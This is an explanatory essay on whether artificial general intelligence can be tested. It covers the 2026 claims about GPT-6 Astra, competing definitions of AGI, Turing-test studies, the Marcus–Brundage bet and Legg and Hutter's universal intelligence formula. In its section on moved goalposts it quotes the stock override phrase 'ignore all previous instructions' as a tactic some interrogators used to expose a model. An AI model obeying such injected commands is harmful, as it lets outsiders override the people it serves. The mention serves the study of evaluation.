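# Can There Be a Test for Artificial General Intelligence?

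## What would a test for AGI have to decide?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system with the breadth and adaptability of human intelligence. Unlike a chess engine or a pocket calculator, which outdoes people at one thing and can do nothing else, AGI would be able to do most things. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how a small group of researchers rallied around the term in the 1990s, when colleagues dismissed talk of thinking machines as crankery. Since then, several large AI companies have made AGI their stated goal. Researchers still disagree about exactly what the term means, and no test for it is generally accepted.

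### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had used Nvidia's chips to train Astra. Huang's post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, mentions the number of chips and the four years from ChatGPT to Astra, but gives no criterion for AGI.

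A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal in the field, reviewed both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). It pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

Brockman might not have disputed this. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He also said that AGI was not a sharp threshold that anyone could measure mathematically. Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, a Swiss report on the briefing, concluded that nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling.

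Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that she did not believe Astra had achieved AGI, because there was no stable enough definition to judge it against. This seems a good reason to withhold a verdict, but it doesn't support a denial, since without such a definition sceptics can't rule out that Astra is AGI any more than others can confirm it.

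Huang's own statements show why the missing definition matters. Earlier in 2026, he had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI existed, using a working definition of AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Someone who accepted that definition would not have needed Astra to conclude that AGI had arrived. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* also reports that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

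### Three kinds of definition

A form-centric definition specifies how an AGI must work, learn or think. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, gave Musser an informal version, in which a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) gives a much more detailed version. It lists five architectural features, including a fusion of information from different senses, a set of core directives, and knowledge structures that the system builds and revises as it goes. To apply this definition, a tester has to find out how the system is organized, and watching it answer questions would not be enough.

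A capability definition specifies what AGI must be able to do, regardless of how it works internally. It usually requires the system to match people across cognitive tasks. In the autumn of 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do on a computer. Mollick noted that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs taken as a whole. He judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met the definition.

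An economic definition is a capability definition that measures capability by paid work or its results. The best-known example is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates two requirements in that phrase. The system must be good at many kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing each step.

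Just before the launch, Brockman was asked about a criterion based on a system's form and answered with one based on its capability. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer wondered whether AGI would need a language model that keeps learning, whereas current systems get by on writing notes to themselves. Brockman replied that it was a detail whether memory sits in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in a scratchpad. He cared about whether the system could learn from its user and adapt.

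Subasioglu and Subasioglu use different labels, process and performance. They also distinguish human-like intelligence (thinking in the way people do) from human-level intelligence (thinking as well as people do), and note that neither implies the other. A system could reach human level by thinking very differently from people, and a system that thinks the way people do could perform badly.

Many definitions combine more than one kind of requirement. The Tribune's news report described AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people on any intellectual task, and added that such a system could adapt to unfamiliar domains without task-specific training. The first requirement is about capability, but the second is partly about where the skill came from, so a tester would need the system's training history as well as its scores.

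Because of these differences, people can agree on the facts, including every published benchmark score, and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that it came with the first large language models. He treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions, and he considers those models general because people could ask them to do almost anything, even though they were barely articulate. Bach has seen far stronger models and still wants a system that learns from much less.

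The range of tasks has also changed. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes it narrowing from any task a person can do, including making coffee or fixing a car, to tasks done at a computer, and then to the economically valuable ones among those. Testing for AGI in the oldest sense requires a robot, but a computer with an internet connection is enough for the newest.

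### From a concept to a score

To operationalize a concept is to turn it into a procedure that returns a measurement or a verdict. People could tell hot from cold long before they could measure temperature, for example, but not reliably, since cool water feels warm to a hand that has just been in snow. The thermometer replaced this feeling with a procedure. Its maker stands a sealed tube of liquid in melting ice and marks the level, does the same in boiling water, and divides the distance between the marks into a hundred equal steps. Two people who disagree about whether a room is warm can then read its temperature off the tube.

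If the tube leaks, it will give a different reading every time, so it will lack reliability, the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. The procedure can also fail in a subtler way when the readings are consistent. A tube of mercury and a tube of alcohol can each give consistent readings and match at the two marks, but they disagree somewhat in between because the two liquids expand differently as they warm. We can't tell which one shows the temperature by taking more readings from the same two tubes. In the nineteenth century, physicists compared thermometers made with many materials and eventually arrived at a theory of heat that defined temperature without reference to any particular liquid.

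In psychology, a construct is an unobserved property that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or general intelligence. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of that construct. AI researchers usually test systems with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's reliability is fairly easy to check by running it again, but its validity is much harder to establish. Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that it is really hard to know whether AI tests measure what people care about.

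A test can be reliable but have poor validity. The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI as OpenAI's systems generating more than $100 billion in profit, a definition that Subasioglu and Subasioglu criticize for separating the term from both capability and mechanism. Accountants could probably agree on the profit figure, but profit also depends on prices, competition and the cost of electricity, so it would be weak evidence of intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu's own definition has the reverse problem, because they consider its sixth component, interconnectedness, essential but concede that they have no independent measure for it.

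A test also has to decide which system a result belongs to, and the September discussion was loose about this. In the days around the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had only helped to formalize and check it. The AGI Society rightly observed that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems can do together. Even naming a single model can leave the system unclear, because the model's score depends on the harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and instructions during a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

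### Tracking, ruling out and certifying

People want an AGI test for at least three purposes, and much of the argument about Astra came from people using a test designed for one purpose for a different one.

The most modest job for a test is tracking progress. To find out whether this year's model is better than last year's, an evaluator needs a scale on which higher scores are better. The scale doesn't have to cover every part of intelligence or have a pass mark. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Science News that people can learn little about real-world capabilities from the benchmark results companies report, but that the results are reasonable for comparing models with one another. Similarly, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, described Astra's result on that test as meaningful progress towards generalization but said it was not claiming the model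 was AGI.

Ruling AGI out takes a necessary condition, something every AGI can do, so that a system that can't do it is not AGI. One good counterexample is enough, which is why sceptics like this kind of argument. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in November 2026, after Elon Musk had greeted an announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the arrival of superintelligence. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reported LeCun's reply that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most seventeen-year-olds learn to do in about twenty hours of practice.

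The logic is valid, but the argument works only if the condition really is necessary. Walsh was doubting that Astra had matched *all* human cognitive capabilities, and against that claim one failure at a simple task is decisive. OpenAI's charter requires only *most* economically valuable work, so a system could fail a hundred trivial tasks and still satisfy it. Similarly, LeCun's car example does not count against a system claimed to meet Mollick's definition, which excludes the physical world. Anyone who wants to rule out AGI by counterexample therefore has to say which definition they are using. Subasioglu and Subasioglu also point out that a system may fail a benchmark because it lacks the capacity, or merely because its training never included the relevant material, and the score alone does not show which.

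Meeting a necessary condition for AGI does not show that a system is AGI. One reader who replied to LeCun recalled mocking ChatGPT in 2024 because it could not count the r's in "strawberry". That failure was a fair objection to a claim of human-level ability, but a later model's correct count only removes the objection.

A test that certifies the arrival of AGI needs a sufficient condition, one that only AGI could satisfy. Proposals of this sort are rarer and more hedged. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, which is weaker than a guarantee. Subasioglu and Subasioglu call the top level of their scale the strongest architectural condition that anyone can now specify, but leave open whether meeting it is enough. Walsh thinks the word "general"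 probably means that there will never be a single test.

One obvious approach is to combine necessary conditions until together they are sufficient, which works only if the list is complete and each test on it measures what it is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, based on a series of increasingly demanding performance tiers. Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that such a series is only as valid as its individual tests, and that different tiers may measure different things.

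Passing a real test is rarely strictly necessary or strictly sufficient for being AGI, so it helps to think in probabilities. Suppose an evaluator gives a system a 10% chance of being AGI, and any AGI would certainly pass the test. A failure then lowers the chance to zero. How much a pass raises it depends on how often systems that are *not* AGI also pass. If half of them do, Bayes' rule gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or only about 18%. If one in a hundred does, the result is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92%. The test rules out AGI equally well in both cases, but it comes close to certifying AGI only in the second.

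Whether a pass can certify general intelligence therefore depends mainly on how often systems without it pass. Nobody can determine that rate from the test alone, and it can rise once developers know what the test contains and train for it.

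## Why did passing the earlier tests not settle the matter?

Alan Turing's imitation game is the best-known test of machine intelligence, and language models now pass the standard version. Even the researchers who ran the trials did not conclude that the models have general intelligence. Their reasons have a lot to do with how the interrogators approached their task.

### Turing's game and its modern trials

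Turing, a British mathematician, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too open to interpretation to be useful, so in 1950 he proposed a game instead. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* describes the first version, in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman by teleprinter and tries to work out which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine replaced one of them. Researchers now usually run the game with one person and one machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human.

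The game is attractive because the interrogator needs no theory of intelligence. Conversation can turn to almost any subject, so an interrogator who suspects a weakness can keep asking about it. Turing imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online participants. Interrogators saw two text conversations side by side and had five minutes before choosing. Some of the language models received a persona prompt to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received background such as recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, but no persona. The researchers also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could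 catch a weak impostor. They later repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine over the person. Guessing would produce a score of 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Online participants, 5 min | Online participants, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
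| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute groups, interrogators took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human 73% of the time. Strictly speaking, they could tell the two apart, since reversing every verdict would have made 73% of them correct, but they misinterpreted the difference they noticed. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does.

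The result also depends on the pass mark. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so a machine would win at least 30% of games. GPT-4.5 exceeded that mark even without the persona, winning 36% of games overall, and ELIZA came within three percentage points of it among the online participants.

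Very few interrogators asked the sort of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the better clues that a witness was human was that the witness didn't know something, so an AGI that answered every question instantly and correctly would probably lose. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

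The persona prompt is the strongest evidence for Bergen's reading, because it raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and can hardly have doubled the model's intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, and that simple tricks alone can't win, because the machine has to seem more human than the actual person in the other window. This is a good defence of the claim that the models can imitate people in conversation, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they are generally intelligent, particularly as the models could not work out for themselves which manner would be convincing.

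In October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues published a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The six tasks were conversation, captioning pictures, associating words, naming an image's main colour, naming the objects in it, and moving one's gaze around it. In most of the tests, the judge looked at a finished response and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

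The study's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives each task a detectability score, which is the average of the share of human responses that judges correctly called human and the share of machine responses they correctly called machine. Judges who were always right would score 1, and judges who guessed would score about 0.5. The scores were 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word associations and 0.57 for conversations, all close to guessing.

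Judges did far better when they could ask their own questions than when they read transcripts. In live chats with one person and GPT-3.5, they identified the machine every time. They made some mistakes against a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards switched off, though their accuracy rose with the number of exchanges. These models are old, so the perfect record is little evidence about newer ones, but the difference between reading a transcript and asking questions is large enough that "passed a Turing test" is an incomplete description of any result.

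A score near 0.5 can also mean that the judges are bad at spotting machines. On control trials that laid identical gaze patterns over different pictures, people were right half the time, so they may not know what human eye movements look like. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to judge the captions, and its detectability score works out to about 0.78, compared with 0.57 for people. The classifier most easily detected Blenderbot, the chatbot that human judges found hardest to spot.

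### Tests of invention and action

Researchers had proposed alternatives to imitation long before any machine passed the standard game. The AGI Society points to a 2020 survey that reviewed several of them, including the four below.

A machine passes the Lovelace test, proposed by Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, if it originates something that its designers cannot explain through its design. This was a demanding standard for hand-written programs, because a programmer could trace a computer-generated story back to the rules that produced it. The developers of a large neural network can't do that even for an ordinary paragraph, so on a strict reading almost any output might pass. A better theory of how such networks operate could later turn a pass into a failure without any change in the machine, so the test measures the designers' understanding at least as much as the machine's originality.

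The other three tests require action. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, and make a cup of coffee. In the robot student test, a machine must enrol at a university, take the same classes as the human students and earn a degree. In Nils Nilsson's employment test, machines must be able to do the jobs people are paid to do.

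A machine can't pass these tests by fluent talk alone, but they differ in how much they cover. A company could pass the coffee test with a robot that worked well only in kitchens. Earning a degree covers more, and employment covers the most, but an employment test could take years to run.

People can argue about a system that has taken none of these tests. When the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with the proposed tests, it gave no results from Astra itself for the imitation game or the Lovelace test, citing only evidence from earlier GPT models.

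### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus and Brundage tried to get breadth by making a list. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on 30 December 2024 that AI systems would give strong evidence of generality if they could do eight of these ten things:

1. follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and answer questions about it;
2. do the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text;
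3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without inventing facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language;
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help;
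8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms;
9. make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms;
10. convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges decides, and may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built the system, provided that building it would take only modest resources (the suggested amount is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks per task). Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten separate systems would not count.

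The bettors describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. A system needs at least two from the last group to reach eight. Nearly all people would fall short of that, so failing the test does not show that a system lacks AGI. One reader commented under the bet that the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks come close to superintelligence.

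The bet is open until the end of 2027. On the prediction site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Marcus pointed to the ten tasks when he responded to Huang's announcement.

Some of the evidence about Astra is relevant to the list but does not settle any item. On ARC-AGI-3, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is relevant to the fourth task, although the benchmark's small puzzle environments cover far less than "almost any" video game. Astra also helped formalize the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which is relevant to the tenth task. The bettors' amended terms for that task require success on 20 out of 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics. The proof might one day count towards the ninth task, but it came from a different model and still needed independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote about it. There is no agreed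 measure for the books and screenplays, so the judges will have to rely on taste.

### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

People who deny that AGI has arrived often face the complaint that they name a new test whenever a machine passes the old one. Marcus is a good case to check because he published his criteria with dates on them.

In a Fortune article about a $100,000 bet he had offered over Elon Musk's predictions, Marcus (2022) wrote that AGI would have to meet at least three of five benchmarks. Four of the five (films, novels, long programs and mathematical proofs) reappear among the ten tasks of 2024, of which a system must complete eight. A system that could do only those four would have passed the 2022 test but would fail the later one, so Marcus did make the test harder.

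Whether this was unfair depends on what each standard was for. The 2022 wording ("would have to") gives a necessary condition, while the 2024 wording describes strong evidence in favour, and someone can consistently hold both. Marcus also settled the new list three years before its deadline, with an opponent who expected to win. Not every change made the task harder. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and they softened the proofs task after the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about it, discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had originally framed it.

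The imitation game is a less clear case. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, reported the 73% result, but its writer was still unwilling to say that AI had passed. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest harder versions, with expert interrogators, prizes for accuracy, or conversations lasting an hour or more. Turing left most of these details open, so stricter versions don't contradict what he wrote. But a critic who adds stricter conditions only after each pass can keep doing so indefinitely and never have to accept that a machine has passed.

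### What a pass is worth

There can be a good reason, unrelated to the meaning of AGI, to demand more after a system passes a test. For example, the evaluator from the earlier calculation starts with a 10% belief that a system is AGI, but a real AGI might pass the test only 95% of the time, perhaps because it sometimes misreads the rules.

The table gives the evaluator's belief after a pass and after a failure, for three rates of false passes. All the numbers are illustrative.

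| Non-AGI systems that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |

Every row uses the same definition of AGI and the same test. With these assumptions, a pass raises the probability of AGI above 50% only if fewer than about 10.6% of systems that are not AGI can pass. A failure is strong evidence against AGI in every row.

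A test can become weaker evidence of general intelligence when developers build systems to pass it. In 1950, only people could hold a conversation, so it was reasonable to guess that a machine that could do so would have much else in common with them. Training on enormous quantities of human writing has since given machines another way to do it. Philosophers had long imagined an extreme alternative, a machine that looks up every reply in a vast table. Jones and Bergen also ran a pilot with seven models and five prompts, then kept the models and persona that worked best. The 73% comes from new games they ran afterwards, so it is not a lucky result from the pilot. This is a fair way to find out whether any current system can imitate a person, but a system selected for its success at imitation is more likely to pass whether or not it is general.

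Estimating the rate of false passes requires systems that everybody agrees are not AGI, such as ELIZA. GPT-4.5 doesn't qualify, because someone like Agüera y Arcas, who thinks the first large language models were already general, would count its win as a correct result. A critic who counts it as a false pass needs evidence from outside the game, such as simple tasks the model fails. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the critic's only reason for faulting the test is that a machine passed it.

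Changing the criterion is evasion when the critic rejects a test he had accepted, can't say how a system without general intelligence would pass it, and won't name a result that would change his mind. An honest revision makes a prediction that could turn out wrong. If the critic thinks the models won by style and small talk, he should expect interrogators who abandon small talk to do better. Jones and Bergen found some support for this. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", though few did so, and they may just have been more skilful. The fifteen-minute games are evidence against the explanation, since extra time didn't help people recognize the models. If later models also pass when asked the strange questions, a critic who relied on this explanation should think AGI somewhat more likely than before.

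People who announce AGI can also change the criterion, for example by dropping physical work from the definition because robots lag behind. They owe a reason for the change, just as the critics do. Marcus and Brundage left physical work out of their bet because they didn't want the outcome to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. That reason is sensible for a bet with a deadline, but it is irrelevant to whether an AGI should be able to make coffee.

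## Can one formula or one number measure general intelligence?

People can argue about moved goalposts partly because somebody had to pick the game or list of tasks for each earlier test. A mathematical definition would avoid that choice by covering every possible task, and anyone who applied it correctly would get the same answer. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the best-known definition of this kind in 2007. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a much simpler measure, a number that AI companies already calculate when they train language models.

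### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then express each part of that description mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. The reward is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes her guess. Because the reward takes the place of instructions, the same setup works for a dog, a person or a program.

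Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer program could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no environment can contribute an unlimited amount to the sum.

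K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print it with a loop. The shortest program that prints a trillion random coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the string of flips itself. The term 2^(−K) is the weight given to the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

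There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. When an IQ test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but hardly anyone would call that the intelligent answer. We expect intelligent people to prefer simple patterns, but it is less clear that simple environments therefore deserve most of the weight in a score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

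Legg and Hutter could rank some simple agents without calculating their exact scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher because it can exploit basic regularities in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the maximum score. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each by 2^(−K) and by how well it fits the evidence so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

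This is purely a capability definition, because it places no conditions on how the agent works inside. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes a common complaint about tests, that a correct answer doesn't show whether a system used a general method or one that works only on that test. The definition addresses this complaint because a method that works in only one environment earns nothing extra in the others, and so adds very little to Υ.

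### A test that somebody could run

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. One obstacle is the infinite number of environments, though a tester could sample them. K is a harder obstacle because, to be sure of having found the shortest program for an environment, the tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. The tester can therefore keep finding shorter programs but may never know that the latest one is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

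In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test based on the same idea but built from parts that a computer can calculate. They replaced K with a measure called Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 10 + 10 = 20. A 15-bit program that does the same job in 16 steps has a total of 15 + 4 = 19, so it counts as simpler. Programs that run forever no longer prevent the calculation, because a tester who has found a program with a total of 19 has only finitely many others to check and can abandon each one once its total passes 19.

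They also restricted the environments. Legg and Hutter's formula includes environments that give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and a real test would waste time on these. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require environments that separate better agents from worse ones, respond quickly, and have balanced expected scores, so that adding up the results is fair. In one of their illustrations, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button.

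The test is "anytime" because the tester can stop it at any time and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. It adapts to the agent being tested, so a weak agent does not spend hours on environments far too hard for it. It also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does. This seems sensible, because under their formula an environment whose program is 30 bits longer than another's gets about a billionth of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on very simple environments.

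Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test shows why interaction matters. It asked people to continue letter series of known complexity, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m) and the harder a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). People's scores correlated highly with their results on a conventional IQ test. But later work showed that specialized programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that series completion may capture only part of intelligence.

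### The same agents in a different order

All these measures depend on the length of programs, which depends on the language they are written in. A program that simulates a chess game takes many lines in an ordinary programming language but a single command in a language with chess built in. In the theory, a "reference machine" serves as the language.

Legg and Hutter argue that K is nearly independent of this choice. Any general-purpose machine can run another machine's programs with a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to every K. This is true, but the weights are powers of two, so each bit added to K halves the weight, and a difference of a few bits can matter a lot.

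Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, P and Q. The environments have K = 1, 2 and 3 on one machine, and K = 3, 2 and 1 on another.

| Environment | P's reward | Q's reward | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| P's total score | – | – | 0.575 | 0.275 |
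| Q's total score | – | – | 0.4375 | 0.70 |

P is more intelligent than Q when measured with the first machine, but less intelligent when measured with the second. The agents are the same in both cases, and the length of each program differs by at most two bits between the machines.

Hutter himself, with Leike, proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that even AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on its own machine, can score close to zero on another. They describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. They then choose a machine on which this environment gets, say, 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI's score is then at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does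 nothing, scores almost the maximum on some machine.

The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction. An ideal predictor that starts with the wrong assumptions makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, but an agent that acts may never get the chance to correct itself. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that initially assigns a very high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from a certain routine. As long as it expects some reward from the routine, this agent sticks to it and never discovers that its initial assumption was wrong.

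Such peculiar machines are hard to rule out because, although Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, there is no accepted account of what makes a machine natural. Physicists solved a similar problem with mercury and alcohol thermometers by using a theory of heat that didn't depend on any particular liquid. In 2010, Markus Müller tried something comparable for reference machines. He asked how easily each machine can simulate the others and looked for a stable distribution over all of them, but no such distribution exists. A tester could also allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

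Leike and Hutter showed that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Wherever two agents first behave differently, one environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. To rank the agents, someone therefore has to decide how much weight each environment gets.

We could reasonably give most weight to environments like those on Earth, but that would change what the test measures. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that an agent with a good deal of built-in knowledge of Earth can beat AIXI on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. But the agent with built-in knowledge may do well because of what its designers told it, while Legg and Hutter wanted to measure how well an agent copes when it has to find things out.

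### Does mathematics rule out a test?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws a broader conclusion from this sort of dependence. He argues that it makes no sense to call a system AGI without naming a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. His definition has nine requirements, including breadth, transfer between tasks and accurate confidence. To meet the breadth requirement, an agent must reach a certain score on all but a small, fixed share of randomly chosen tasks.

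He argues persuasively that whether an agent passes a test depends on how much weight the test gives each task. An agent that writes well and drives badly will pass a test made up mostly of writing but fail one made up mostly of driving. A claim that a system is AGI is therefore incomplete unless the person making it says which tasks count and how much.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy an agent's status as AGI, but his proof doesn't establish this. The proof adds a task that the agent fails, which must make up a larger share of the new mix than the share of failures the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and an agent fails on 1%. If the mix changes by three percentage points, the agent fails on at most 4% and still meets the breadth requirement. Only an agent already at the limit can lose its status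 through an arbitrarily small change. The proof of his theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap, since its last step is valid only if the definition tolerates no failures.

Another of Majumdar's theorems concerns a tester who watches an agent attempt a finite number of tasks but doesn't know the mix they come from. He concludes that no rule for reaching a verdict can be reliable for every possible mix. He is right about borderline cases, because no practical sample will distinguish an agent that fails on 5% of tasks from one that fails on 5.001%. Every measuring instrument has this limitation, though, and it does little harm if the tester leaves a margin. An agent that fails at least 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting 59 random tasks right in a row, so such a run is decent evidence of a lower failure rate.

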